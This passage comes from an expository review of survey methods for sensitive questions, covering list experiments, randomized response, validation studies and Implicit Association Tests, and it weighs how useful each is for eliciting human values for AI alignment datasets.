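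Other aims require even more people. A list experiment with 1,000 respondents has an 80% chance of detecting bias in a direct question only if the bias is at least 16 percentage points. With 2,000 respondents, it has the same chance of detecting a difference in prevalence between two groups only if the difference is more than 20 points. A list experiment of ordinary size would probably not show whether poets crave praise more than novelists do.

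### Getting more from each respondent

Half the respondents in a standard list experiment never see the sensitive item. The double list experiment, which Miller also proposed, uses two lists of control items so that everyone sees it. All respondents answer both lists, but a random half get the sensitive item on list A and the rest get it on list B. Everyone is therefore in the treatment group for one list and the control group for the other. Averaging the two estimates cuts the variance by about half. Comparing them also gives a rough check, since two lists with the same sensitive item should produce similar estimates. But each respondent has twice as much counting to do, and according to *Can you repeat the question?*, counting already adds to the work of searching one's memory.

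Better control items help about as much. Miller advised choosing items that tend not to apply to the same people, so that most people's totals are similar. For example, a writer would usually agree with only one of "I do my best work before breakfast" and "I do my best work after midnight". The totals still need to vary somewhat, because if everyone's control total were exactly two, an answer of "three" would reveal that the sensitive item applied to the respondent.

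Another approach is to ask everyone the direct question too. If nobody falsely confesses, those who say yes have the trait, and the only uncertainty concerns those who say no. Aronow and colleagues therefore estimate prevalence as

share who say yes + share who say no × list estimate among those who say no

They tried this on 500 people recruited online. When asked directly, 11.0% said Muslims should not be allowed to teach in public schools. Among the other 89%, the list experiment put the share holding this view at about 8.7%. The combined estimate is 0.110 + 0.89 × 0.087, or about 18.7%, compared with 16.6% from the list alone. The standard error was still 7.4 points, so the data don't show that anyone concealed this view.

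The gain in precision depends on how many people say yes. The combination reduced variance by as much as 67% for harmless subjects such as nuclear power, but by only 14–20% for the two sensitive ones, dislike of Muslim teachers and of Spanish-speaking neighbours. The method thus helps least with the traits people are most reluctant to admit. False confessions would also push the estimate too high, and a few people in the records examined earlier did make them.

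Researchers can get much more precise estimates if they already know the true prevalence for part or all of the sample. In one study of a ballot measure on abortion, using the official vote totals cut the variance by 88%, but no such totals exist for most values.

| Design | Reduction in variance | Respondents needed to match a direct question put to 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard list | – | 28,000 |
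| Double list | about 50% | 14,000 |
| Well-chosen control items | 40–55% | 12,600–16,800 |
| List plus direct question, sensitive subjects | 14–20% | 22,400–24,100 |
| List plus known totals | 88% | 3,400 |

The last column applies each reduction to the example of 28,000. It is only a rough guide because the original studies started from lists of different quality.

### Randomized response and endorsement experiments

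Randomized response, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, uses chance to hide what an answer means. In one version, the respondent rolls a die that the interviewer can't see. If it shows one to four, he answers the sensitive question. If it shows five or six, he answers a harmless one for which the share of yes answers is known, such as whether his mother was born in the first half of the year. Suppose half of all mothers were, and 40% of respondents say yes. Then 0.40 = ⅔ × π* + ⅓ × ½, so the prevalence π* is 35%. With 2,000 people the standard error would be about 1.6 points, much smaller than for a typical list experiment. But respondents have to understand the procedure and trust it. Rinken and colleagues remark in *Response Error in a List Experiment* that such requests may confuse or even irritate people. A nervous respondent can also say no whatever the die shows, because a yes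 still looks suspicious.

An endorsement experiment measures attitudes toward a controversial group without asking people about the group. Researchers ask a random half of the sample how much they support a policy, such as prison reform. They ask the other half the same question, but mention that the group, perhaps an armed militia, endorses the policy. Suppose average support on a five-point scale is 3.4 without the endorsement and 3.1 with it. The drop of 0.3 suggests that people on balance dislike the militia. It doesn't show how many people do, because mild dislike shared by everyone could produce the same drop as strong dislike among a few. Some people may also treat the endorsement as information about the policy and infer that the reform must be bad for public order. Asking about several policies reduces the influence of any single one. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2015) tested endorsement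 experiments, list experiments and direct questions against known results.

### What a list cannot reach

A list experiment estimates a rate for a group. It can show that about 60% of writers favour readers who praise them, but it can't show whether a particular novelist does, and this keeps him anonymous. Researchers can use statistical models to estimate separate rates for men and women or for young and old, but they need large samples. A developer can't use these estimates to correct one person's ranking of two answers.

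A list experiment does not correct for self-deception. To give an honest total, the novelist has to decide privately whether the item about praise applies to him. If he can't admit to himself that it does, he will leave it out, and the estimate will be too low by the share of people like him. Blair and colleagues therefore treat self-deception as a violation of the "no liars" assumption. If a list and a direct question give the same estimate, people may have been honest both times or deceived themselves both times.

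A list experiment also requires researchers to think of the sensitive item before the survey begins. Miller could study heroin use because it was already well known. If no researcher suspects that a taste for praise affects what writers want from an AI system, no list will include it. A respondent might still mention it in the comment box of a direct survey, but respondents in a list experiment can only say how many items apply to them.

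## What list experiments have found people to hide

List experiments are so much less precise than direct questions that they are worth running only where people hide a good deal. To find out where that is, Blair and colleagues tried to collect every list experiment conducted up to the end of 2017. List and direct estimates differed most on support for authoritarian regimes, moderately on vote buying, and hardly at all on racial, religious or sexual prejudice. But neither a gap nor its absence proves whether people answered the direct question honestly. A few researchers have compared list estimates with the truth, and some of them found that careless counting had produced the gap.

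### Three decades of experiments

Blair and colleagues found 487 experiments by searching Google Scholar, two research archives and seven years of conference programmes, following up citations and obtaining data from other researchers. Of these, 285 also had an estimate from a direct question, and they kept the 264 in which people might be expected to misreport in a particular direction. Many scholars told them about experiments they hadn't tried to publish because they had "not found anything". Leaving out such studies would normally make the average bias look too large. But some researchers set out to show that there was no bias, so it is hard to say whether the missing studies make the average look too large or too small.

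For each experiment, Blair and colleagues subtracted the list estimate from the direct one. A negative result means that fewer people admitted the trait when asked directly than the list estimate implies. They then averaged the results within each topic, allowing the true bias to vary from study to study. The 95% interval shows how uncertain the average is, and a wider range shows where the true bias in a new study on the same topic would probably fall.

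The figures below come from the article's summary table. *Errata* corrects eleven mistakes in the article's text, and in each case the table was right. For example, the text gives the wrong sign for one estimate about attitudes to gay people and wrongly puts the wider range for racial prejudice at −16 to 16 points. The corrections don't change the article's conclusions.

| Topic | Expected error | Average bias, in points (95% interval) | Likely range in a new study | Experiments |
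|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Overreporting | +14 (7 to 21) | −14 to 42 | 21 |
| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | Underreporting | −8 (−16 to 0) | −31 to 16 | 13 |
| Vote buying | Underreporting | −8 (−13 to −4) | −25 to 8 | 19 |
| Voter turnout | Overreporting | +7 (−1 to 14) | −12 to 26 | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Underreporting | +4 (−2 to 9) | −5 to 12 | 9 |
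| Religious prejudice | Underreporting | −1 (−7 to 4) | −12 to 9 | 12 |
| Prejudice about sexual orientation | Underreporting | −1 (−8 to 6) | −22 to 20 | 16 |
| Tolerance about sexual orientation | Overreporting | −2 (−19 to 14) | −31 to 27 | 5 |
| All topics | Underreporting | −4 (−5 to −2) | −26 to 19 | 196 |
| All topics | Overreporting | +12 (8 to 15) | −13 to 36 | 68 |

The averages are a poor guide to any one survey. Subtracting 14 points from the 89% of Russians who told pollsters they supported Putin would give 75%, but the bias in a new study could plausibly be three times that size, or zero.

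Blair and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that sensitivity explains at most a small part of the exaggerated turnout in surveys. Turnout in the first American election survey was 11 points too high, and a bias of seven points would be more than half of that.

### Do people report their prejudices honestly?

Blair and colleagues were surprised by the results on prejudice, and they write that people appear to report it honestly. The argument for this needs several premises:

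- People admit about as much prejudice to a direct question as they do on a list.
- The experiments were large enough to show a difference if there was one.
- A list gives prejudiced people enough cover to count the sensitive item truthfully.
- The items cover the prejudices we care about.
- Prejudiced people know that they are prejudiced.

The averages support the claim that answers were similar, but an average near zero can hide errors in opposite directions. One of the surveys on race, the 1994 Multi-Investigator Study, had a bias of about −10 points for questions on policy and +10 for questions on topics such as interracial dating or a black family moving in next door. Taken at face value, the +10 means that people openly claimed racist feelings they didn't have. That could happen in social circles that admire such talk, but it seems more likely that some respondents understated their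 total count to avoid being associated with the sensitive item.

Small samples are a serious problem for single experiments. Blair and colleagues judge that 98 of the 264 were so small that a direct question would probably have been more accurate. Another 107 were large enough to improve on a direct question but too small to show reliably that it was biased. The remaining 59 could do both. Pooling the experiments helps, but more for some prejudices than others. If 20% of people disliked a religious minority and a third of them denied it, the bias would be about −7 points. That is just inside the interval for religious prejudice, so the pooled results can't rule it out. For racial prejudice the interval stops at about −2 points, so if 20% held the view in question, no more than about an eighth of them could have denied it. Blair and colleagues are more cautious and say only that they can rule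 out average biases of 10 or 15 points in most cases.

They mention insufficient cover as a possible explanation of the results on race, but this fits poorly with the results on authoritarian regimes. If a list gives people enough protection to withhold support from a government that might imprison them, it should give enough to someone who fears an interviewer's disapproval. However, the list contains the same sensitive words as a direct question, and some people may not want to associate themselves with those words in either format.

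The choice of items matters more. Only nine experiments dealt with race, and Blair and colleagues limit their conclusion to the narrow attitudes those questions measured. A man might not mind having a black neighbor and still prefer not to hire a black applicant. The contrast within the 1994 survey also suggests that different questions could have produced a different average.

List experiments can't correct for self-deception, so they would give the same results as direct questions even if many people were denying their prejudices to themselves. Researchers have tried to address this with implicit measures, which infer attitudes from speed or errors in a task, though these may measure something different.

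On the questions researchers have tried, concealing individual answers in a list did not lead noticeably more people to admit prejudice. This offers some reassurance to a developer who worries that people hide such views from interviewers, at least about race. But it doesn't establish that people answer honestly, and it doesn't address whether they know their own views.

### An abortion vote in Mississippi

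A better way to judge a list experiment is to ask about something with a known answer. In November 2011, Mississippi voted on an amendment declaring that life begins at conception. A telephone poll the day before found that 44% of likely voters planned to oppose it, and most commentators expected it to pass. It failed, with 57.6% voting against it. The polls were much more accurate on other parts of the ballot.

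Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, telephoned 2,655 people who had voted, according to state records. They chose 19 counties where the no vote was higher than the Republican vote would suggest, because they expected no voters there to be especially reluctant to say how they had voted. In these counties 65.3% had voted no, but when asked directly, only 30% of respondents said they had. Another 45% said they had voted yes, and most of the others refused to answer or said they didn't know. Among those who answered yes or no, about 40% said no, 25 points below the actual vote.

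Most respondents answered by one or two indirect methods before getting the direct question, and a small group got only the direct question. In the endorsement experiment, interviewers asked for opinions of Governor Phil Bryant and told some people that he had campaigned for the amendment. In the randomized response method, people tossed a coin twice and said yes if the second toss was heads or if they had voted for the amendment. About half of those who voted no would say yes because of the coin, so the share saying no should be half the share who voted no. 31.5% said no, which implies that 63% voted no.

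| Method | Average error across counties, in points | Did not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | −23 to −25 | 19% |
| List experiment | −15 to −18 | 2% |
| Endorsement experiment | +3 to +8 | under 1% |
| Randomized response | +2 to +5 | 13% |

The errors are given as ranges because Rosenfeld and colleagues adjusted for missing respondents in three ways. Only 5.3% of the people they tried to reach took part, so the sample may be unusual. But the methods drew on the same pool of respondents, so an unusual sample can't explain why randomized response and the direct question gave such different answers, and many people must have concealed their votes when asked directly.

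The list experiment did badly. Simple subtraction gave an estimate of 43.8% for the no vote, which was barely more accurate than the direct question's estimate. The smaller errors in the table come from a statistical model. The data also failed the test for design effects, with one type of respondent having an estimated share of −3%.

Randomized response also had problems. About 8% of people answered no to a practice question to which everyone should have said yes, and 65% of those willing to report their first toss said it was heads. Saying no whatever the coin shows usually hides the embarrassing trait, but here the embarrassing vote was no, so this habit would have pushed the estimate towards the truth. Rosenfeld and colleagues compared counties for signs of this and found none.

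### Voters whom the list counted as non-voters

The Mississippi records gave only totals, but Kuhn and Vivyan, in *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice*, could check individual respondents. They ran list experiments on turnout after the 2017 elections, with 3,455 people in New Zealand and 3,189 in London. The sensitive item was having voted, and they used the official rolls to verify this for almost all of the New Zealanders and about four-fifths of the Londoners.

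Both lists worked by the usual standards. They passed the standard tests and gave higher estimates of non-voting than direct questions did, closer to the official rates. In New Zealand, the estimate from the direct question was 15.8 points too low, and the estimate from the list was 10.2 points too low.

Kuhn and Vivyan then did the subtraction separately for people who had voted and people who had not. The list should show 0% non-voting among voters and 100% among non-voters, so any other result is an error.

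| Survey and method | Voters counted as non-voters | Non-voters counted as voters |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, direct question | 0.2% | 29% |
| New Zealand, list | 7.5% | 39% |
| London, direct question | 1.5% | 27% |
| London, list | 7.9% | 43% |

There was no sign that the lists made non-voters more honest, although there were so few non-voters that the New Zealand figure of 39% could be anywhere from 6% to 73%. Errors among voters raised the estimates. In New Zealand, 5.5% of the people in the list experiment had not voted. The list produced an estimate of 10.4%, and about two-thirds of that came from people who had voted. The direct question gave about 4.3%, despite the lying.

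Kuhn and Vivyan think many of these people were rushing. In their London sample, 12% of respondents answered the list question quickly and couldn't recall its first or last item. The list was much less accurate than the direct question for this group, but for everyone else the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Their results suggest that lists suit traits that are both common and embarrassing. By their calculation, 7–14% of people answered carelessly, depending on the assumptions. If the figure is 14%, half of the careless people are misclassified, and the list stops all lying, then the list misclassifies 7% of the sample. A direct question misclassifies everyone who has the trait and denies it. In New Zealand, 5.5% had the trait and 29% of them denied it, so a direct question misclassified 1.6% of the sample. In the earlier example, 60% of the writers liked praise and a third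 of those denied it, so a direct question would misclassify 20% and a list would do better.

### Dinner with the prime minister

Careless answers pull a list estimate towards the middle, so the estimate can be above zero even for something nobody does. Ostwald and Riambau (2019), in *Placebo Statements in List Experiments*, measured this effect in a face-to-face survey in Singapore. They gave 757 people four neutral statements. Another 492 saw the same four plus a fifth, which said that the prime minister had invited them to dinner at his official residence the following week.

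The average count should have been the same in both groups, but it was 1.72 for the shorter list and 1.85 for the longer one, which would imply that 13% of Singaporeans were expected at dinner. Among people with a college education, the average was 1.74 for both lists. Among those with primary schooling or none, it was 1.49 for the shorter list and 2.08 for the longer one. Only 146 people were in that group, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance alone. Ostwald and Riambau recommend adding a false but plausible statement to the control list so that both lists are the same length.

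In an online survey of 3,000 Americans, one list experiment added a statement about being abducted by aliens. *List Experiment Design, Non-Strategic Respondent Error, and Item Count Technique Estimators* (Ahlquist, 2017) reports that 2.4% of the people who saw it said all five statements were true of them, which would mean they had also served on a jury, had a tax audit and had a flight cancelled in the same year. On other lists, between 2% and 3% chose the maximum, whatever the sensitive item was. Ahlquist describes the estimate for abductions from simple subtraction as close to zero, but Ostwald and Riambau calculate about seven points from what appear to be the same data. Statistical models that assume everyone who picks the highest count is telling the truth gave far larger estimates. In Ahlquist's simulations, when 3% of people picked the maximum, such a model overstated a rare trait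 by about 15 points, more than twice the error from simple subtraction.

List experiments don't always inflate estimates. In *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, Wolter and Diekmann asked 2,607 German students and 3,203 Swiss adults about dengue fever, Chagas disease and having received a donated organ, all extremely rare in those countries. In five of six tests, the list estimate was not significantly above zero. Respondents had a trial question first, which may have helped. The crosswise model, a relative of randomized response, did worse. In this method, people say only whether their answers to a sensitive question and a harmless one are the same or different. It produced estimates of up to 15% for things that practically nobody had experienced.

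These errors affect the topics in the meta-analysis differently. Suppose 12% of people admit to selling their votes, and that is the true rate. If 14% of respondents answered the list at random, the list estimate would be about five points too high, which is most of the average gap for vote buying. Surveys on vote buying often take place in poorer countries, where more respondents have little schooling. Random answers are a less likely explanation for the gap in support for authoritarian regimes. If true support were 89%, about 36% of respondents would have to answer at random to create a gap of 14 points.

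### Later evidence, and people who use AI to answer surveys

Later reviews mostly confirm that list estimates differ from direct ones in the expected direction. Ehler, Wolter and Junkermann (2021), in *Sensitive Questions in Surveys*, combined 303 estimates from 89 articles. They found a positive average effect and no sign that selective publication had exaggerated it, but the results varied so much that they could not be confident a new list experiment would work. *A Meta-analysis of the Relative Effectiveness of the Item Count Technique* reports an average difference of 8.9 points across 246 estimates from 54 studies. *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model* (Schnell and Thomas) reports an average difference of 4.9 points across 141 items for that method.

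All of these averages compare one method with another. Ehler and colleagues' review explicitly counts a higher estimate of an undesirable trait as a better one, and the New Zealand list looked successful by the same standard. Ostwald and Riambau pooled experiments that preceded their own and found that an impossible statement added about eight points by itself, nearly as much as the 8.9-point difference. Some of the apparent candour in these reviews is therefore probably careless answering, although Wolter and Diekmann's results suggest that the share varies greatly between surveys.

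In value elicitation, the answers are supposed to be the respondents' own, so it matters whether people who take surveys for money get an AI system to help them. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, recruited 2,500 workers on Prolific, a platform that supplies research participants. They asked 504 of them directly whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study, and 11.3% said yes. The other 1,996 took a double list experiment after working through an example correctly. Their estimated rate of AI use was 14.2%, and chance could easily explain the difference.

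Taken alone, this suggests that people had little to hide. But Sehgal and colleagues also examined the ChatGPT histories of 408 other workers, who had agreed to share them along with their Prolific records. Of these workers, 68.4% had used ChatGPT for help on at least one study. All 408 used ChatGPT weekly, as did about 63% of the survey sample. If they were typical of weekly users, at least 43% of all workers would have used AI on a study at some point, three times the list estimate.

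Concealment is only one possible reason for this difference. The 408 workers had completed an average of about 1,700 tasks each during the period studied, so they had many chances to use ChatGPT once and forget it. Some may not count asking a chatbot about a single question as using it to complete a study. The people who agreed to share their histories may also have been unusual. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to survey people whose histories they already had, as Kuhn and Vivyan did with voters.

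The logs show AI help in only 1% of 712,930 submissions, and 5% of workers accounted for almost two-thirds of it. But 55% of the assisted submissions included AI-written material for a personal or subjective answer, such as an attitude or a preference, so a small part of what researchers record as human preferences comes from a language model.

### Where hidden bias is best established

The topics below are in order of how firmly the evidence shows that people conceal something, which is different from how much they conceal.

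| Topic | Best evidence of concealment | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to vote | Official rolls show that more than a quarter of non-voters claim to have voted, while voters almost never claim the opposite | Some have forgotten, and lists did not recover the truth |
| Opposing the Mississippi amendment | Direct answers fell 25 points short of the result, and randomized response nearly closed the gap | One vote, in counties chosen because concealment seemed likely |
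| Views of authoritarian regimes | An average gap of 14 points for support, too large to blame on ordinary carelessness | No record of true opinion, and wide variation between studies |
| Selling votes | An average gap of eight points across 19 experiments | Careless answers could produce much of it |
| Using AI to answer surveys | Chat logs show far more use than workers report | Different people, and the list found no clear gap |
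| Racial, religious and sexual prejudice | No average gap in the expected direction that chance could not explain | Lists cannot detect prejudice that people deny to themselves |

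## Implicit measures of attitudes people do not report

A list experiment keeps an answer secret, but the respondent still has to know the answer and be willing to count it. Psychologists designed implicit measures to avoid both requirements. *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced the best known, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which people use two keys to sort words into categories. Most people sort faster when flowers and pleasant words share a key than when insects and pleasant words do. The difference in speed indicates how much more closely they associate flowers than insects with pleasantness.

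### Seven blocks and a score

We could test the novelist's stated preference for his blunt editor over his admiring sister with an IAT built from photographs of the two. He would press a left or right key as each photograph or word appeared, as fast as he could without making many mistakes. *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji, 2003) gives the standard sequence, shown here with the editor and the sister as the categories.

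| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Sister | Editor |
| 2 | 20 | Pleasant words | Unpleasant words |
| 3 (practice) | 20 | Sister, pleasant words | Editor, unpleasant words |
| 4 (test) | 40 | Sister, pleasant words | Editor, unpleasant words |
| 5 | 20 | Editor | Sister |
| 6 (practice) | 20 | Editor, pleasant words | Sister, unpleasant words |
| 7 (test) | 40 | Editor, pleasant words | Sister, unpleasant words |

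Half of test-takers get the two combinations in the opposite order, because practicing one tends to slow people down on the other.

The scoring uses only the four combined blocks. The researcher drops any response slower than ten seconds and excludes anyone who gave more than a tenth of their responses in under 300 milliseconds, since that person was probably pressing keys without looking. Each error counts as the average time of the correct responses in that block plus 600 milliseconds. If the novelist got 18 of the 20 trials in block 3 right, in 720 milliseconds on average, his two errors count as 1,320 each and raise the block's average to 780. The researcher then subtracts the average time for one combination from the average for the other and divides the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much his times varied over the two blocks.

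| Blocks | Sister with pleasant | Editor with pleasant | Difference | Standard deviation | Difference ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice (3 and 6) | 780 ms | 900 ms | 120 ms | 300 ms | 0.40 |
| Test (4 and 7) | 700 ms | 820 ms | 120 ms | 240 ms | 0.50 |

The average of the last column, 0.45, is his D score. Dividing by his own variability matters because slow people tend to show larger differences in raw time whatever their attitudes. Under the older scoring method, slower people tended to get more extreme scores, and the D score nearly removes this link.

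A score of 0.45 has no natural unit. Project Implicit, the website that offers the test to the public, uses conventional labels such as "slight" or "strong" for ranges of scores. Even zero is a little uncertain, since someone with no preference could appear to lean mildly either way depending on which combination came first, as Greenwald and colleagues conceded in 1998. The score also doesn't show whether the novelist was faster with his sister because he likes being praised or just because he likes her, and either may be true.

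The affect misattribution procedure relies on mistaken judgements instead of speed. A person sees a photograph, then a Chinese character he can't read, and has to judge whether the character is pleasant while ignoring the photograph. If the novelist finds 62% of the characters pleasant after seeing his sister and 48% after seeing his editor, his feelings about the two have apparently influenced his judgements. Critics found that the effect was much larger on trials where people said the photograph had influenced them, which suggests that they knew what was happening. *The Affect Misattribution Procedure (AMP) Measures Evaluations without Intention or Awareness* (Kurdi, Melnikoff and colleagues, 2023) defends the procedure with seven experiments on 2,350 people. People might also work out the influence only afterwards, from the answer they have just given.

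### Hidden, unnoticed or merely familiar

In a test on race in the 1998 paper, 26 white American students sorted pleasant and unpleasant words along with first names typical of black or white Americans. When they rated each group on pairs of adjectives such as "good" and "bad", 19 of the 26 reported no preference or a preference for black people. But 25 of the 26 sorted faster when white names shared a key with pleasant words. Greenwald and colleagues saw this as a discouraging sign of how widespread unconscious prejudice is. However, the students did report a preference when they rated each group from 0 (cold) to 99 (warm), scoring white people almost nine points higher on average.

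A person's score on an implicit measure could differ from his survey answer for three reasons. He may know he has the attitude and hide it. He may have it without being aware of it. Or he may have picked up an association from his culture without sharing the attitude. For example, a writer who has heard many jokes about editors butchering manuscripts may associate editors with pain and still be grateful to his own editor.

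People do hide some of these attitudes. Goedderz (2023) reviews evidence that scores and answers agree less among people motivated to control their prejudice, and more when researchers lead participants to expect a test that will expose their attitudes. But hiding can't be the whole explanation. In the data from 2003, the correlation between scores and answers was about 0.79 for George Bush against Al Gore, 0.36 for race and 0.17 for young against old people. If people were only hiding their views, the correlation should be lowest for the most sensitive subject, but raters in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018) judged views about race to be much more sensitive than views about age. List experiments also found little hidden racial prejudice.

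The cultural reading began as an objection that the white students knew the white names better, and people tend to like what they know. Greenwald and colleagues replied that words for insects and weapons are more common in English than words for flowers and musical instruments, yet people still associated flowers and instruments with pleasantness. This shows that familiarity isn't the only cause, but it could still have inflated the result for race. Nosek and Hansen asked people how warmly they felt towards each group and how warmly they thought the average person felt. They concluded that test scores are more closely related to a person's own attitudes than to their knowledge of other people's.

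Automatic evaluations may involve more than association. Melnikoff (2025) proposes that they also draw on a person's model of how the world works, as deliberate evaluations do. If so, a fast response could reflect the person's judgement as well as what they have heard.

An implicit measure doesn't require people to be aware of the attitude it measures. This has often been used to argue that people are unaware of their attitudes, but as Gawronski (2019) points out, it is true of the method whether or not they are aware. Low correlations between implicit measures and self-reports don't establish unawareness either, since an unreliable test would also produce them, as would a question about considered opinions instead of gut feelings.

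### When people predict their own scores

Hahn and colleagues (2014) tested whether people are aware of their implicit attitudes by asking them to predict their scores on five IATs they were about to take. The tests compared black, Asian and Latin American people with white people, celebrities with ordinary people, and children with adults. Participants also answered ordinary questions about their feelings. According to Goedderz, the correlation between each person's five predictions and five scores averaged 0.54, compared with only 0.20 for the ordinary answers.

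Participants were worse at judging how they compared with other people. For a single test, the correlation across participants between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.31. They chose milder labels than the test would have given them, and on average believed they were less biased than the other participants, which can't be true of the group as a whole.

The main result has held up. *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, 2024) combined 17 replications and found an average within-person correlation of 0.56 after a statistical correction. The correlation was 0.61 in laboratories and 0.37 online. Hahn ran or closely supervised all 17, so they are less independent than 17 separate studies would be. *Awareness and Calibration* reports similar success with cakes and other baked goods, and *Further Evidence for Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (2025) extends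 the finding to other implicit measures.

Shared cultural knowledge explains part of this accuracy, since anyone who knows that a society looks down on a group could guess that the test will show it. In *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022) asked people to predict their scores on five tests of gender stereotypes. Their predictions were more accurate than those of randomly chosen other participants, so they evidently also knew something about themselves in particular.

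The more serious challenge is that people may infer their implicit scores from their conscious opinions when they predict them. *Unconscious mental content in implicit evaluation* reports eight experiments with 6,794 people designed to rule this out. Participants learned about unfamiliar people or things in a way that pushed their stated opinions in one direction and their implicit scores in the other. They often wrongly predicted that their scores would move the way their opinions had. An earlier version of the paper, *Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined*, puts the link between prediction and score at 0.35 for people whose opinions and scores agreed, and 0.06 for those whose diverged. *The Explicit Anchor* found the same pattern in 3,182 people who learned about made-up words, and their predictions were worse than chance when opinions and scores diverged.

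One small study suggests otherwise. In *Examining the Processes Underlying Accurate Prediction of Implicit Attitudes*, Andreychik and Bayha (2025) showed some of their 204 participants a new image 30 times, too briefly for them to notice. Only those participants accurately predicted their reactions to it.

Attitudes that researchers create in a few minutes may produce a fainter feeling than ones people have had since childhood, so the large experiments don't show that people lack insight into their views on race. They do show that accurate prediction is weak evidence of introspection. For familiar groups, Hahn's results still count against the idea that people have no access to what the test measures. They also make concealment less likely, since participants told the researchers which biases to expect, though perhaps they saw no point in hiding what a test was about to reveal. The results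 fit best with a reaction that people can notice if they attend to it but don't accept as their opinion. They don't settle whether someone who rejects such a reaction holds the attitude, and experiments may not be able to settle that.

Hahn and Goedderz take a similar middle position in *Trait-unconsciousness, State-unconsciousness, Preconsciousness, and Social Miscalibration in the Context of Implicit Evaluations*. They think people can fail to notice these reactions at particular times but are not permanently unable to notice them. This would explain why many people are surprised by their results even though they could have predicted them if asked beforehand.

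### How repeatable the scores are

In the data from 2003, the two halves of a single race IAT correlated at 0.56, and the two halves of an IAT comparing Bush and Gore correlated at 0.77. These figures understate the consistency of the whole test, because longer tests are more consistent. But scores also change between sittings, with an average correlation of about 0.50 according to Greenwald and Lai's 2020 review of the field.

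A correlation of 0.50 between sittings is low for a test of an individual. Suppose D scores in the novelist's population have a standard deviation of 0.4. The 95% margin of error around his 0.45 is then about 0.55 either way. His usual score could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 1.00, and the website's label for it might be anything from no preference to a strong one.

### How well the scores predict behaviour

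Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues published the first large meta-analysis of the IAT in 2009. According to Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015), it found that the IAT predicted racial discrimination about twice as well as people's own reports did, with correlations of 0.236 and 0.117. In *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013) concluded that the IAT did no better than simple direct questions and predicted little except brain activity. Kurdi and colleagues later combined 217 research reports covering 36,071 people. Replication Index, a blog critical of the test, compares the later averages.

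| Meta-analysis | Behaviour | Average correlation with the IAT | Share of variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues (2009) | Racial discrimination | 0.24 | 5.6% |
| Oswald and colleagues | Racial and ethnic discrimination | 0.15 | 2.2% |
| Kurdi and colleagues | Behaviour towards many social groups | 0.10 | 0.9% |

The averages differ partly because the reviewers counted different things. The 2009 team averaged all the outcomes in a study into one figure, while Oswald and colleagues separated outcomes such as body posture, votes and brain scans, and could not reproduce some of the earlier team's coding. Kurdi and colleagues deliberately included studies that had measured IAT scores and some behaviour only incidentally, such as one that related racial attitudes to tobacco use. The average correlation in these studies was 0.05, compared with 0.13 in studies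 whose only aim was to examine the link between the two.

How the IAT compares with direct questions depends on which questions are used. Oswald and colleagues note that the direct questions in the 2009 review had correlations of only about 0.12 with discrimination, while two other meta-analyses had found about 0.25 for direct measures of prejudice. The IAT may have outperformed direct questions in the 2009 review because those particular questions were weak predictors.

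Small samples also make the results harder to interpret. The median sample in Kurdi and colleagues' review was 40 people, enough to reliably detect only correlations of 0.43 or more. They also estimated that the true correlation in a new study would probably lie between −0.14 and 0.32. They argue that this much variation makes any single average misleading.

Defenders therefore ask when the test works. In 13 results from studies with five favourable features, including a standard IAT and behaviour that closely matched the attitude, the average correlation between the test and behaviour was 0.37. In six results from studies that lacked these features, it was 0.02. *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes* gives an example of a close match. An IAT on Afro-textured hair predicted support for a black plaintiff in a related legal case, even after accounting for people's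 stated judgements. Kurdi and colleagues also found that implicit and direct measures each predicted some behaviour that the other did not (0.14 and 0.11), and saw no sign that researchers had suppressed failures. Small effects can also add up when many officials make many decisions.

These are reasonable points, although 13 results are few, and the reviewers identified the favourable features from the same data. Critics reply that the averages remain small however they are calculated. *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, the Oswald team's answer to the 2015 paper, argues that all the meta-analyses agree on this. Replication Index's *Willful Incompetence* (2025) objects that psychologists treat a disagreement between two measures as the discovery of two attitudes, when one of the measures may be poor. Jussim, Careem and colleagues (2019), in *Do IAT Scores Explain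 Racial Gaps*, doubt that the test cleanly measures either bias or association, but accept that it modestly predicts discrimination.

Correlations don't show that whatever the test measures causes the behaviour. If it did, changing people's scores should change how they behave. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. Most procedures moved implicit scores by less than 0.3 standard deviations. Their effects on behaviour were trivial, and changes in scores did not account for the changes in behaviour that did occur. These results don't support the idea that lowering someone's score will make them treat people better, but most of the studies used one short session, so they can't rule out that a lasting change would matter.

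### What these measures could add to value elicitation

An average correlation of 0.10 is nearly useless for classifying individuals. If scores and behaviour both follow a bell curve, about 53 of every 100 people with above-average scores will also discriminate more than average, compared with 50 by chance. Even at 0.37, the figure is only 62. A developer who removed raters from an alignment dataset because of their IAT scores would therefore be choosing them almost at random. People can also fake their scores, according to research reviewed in *Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures*, and raters would have a reason to if their pay depended on the result.

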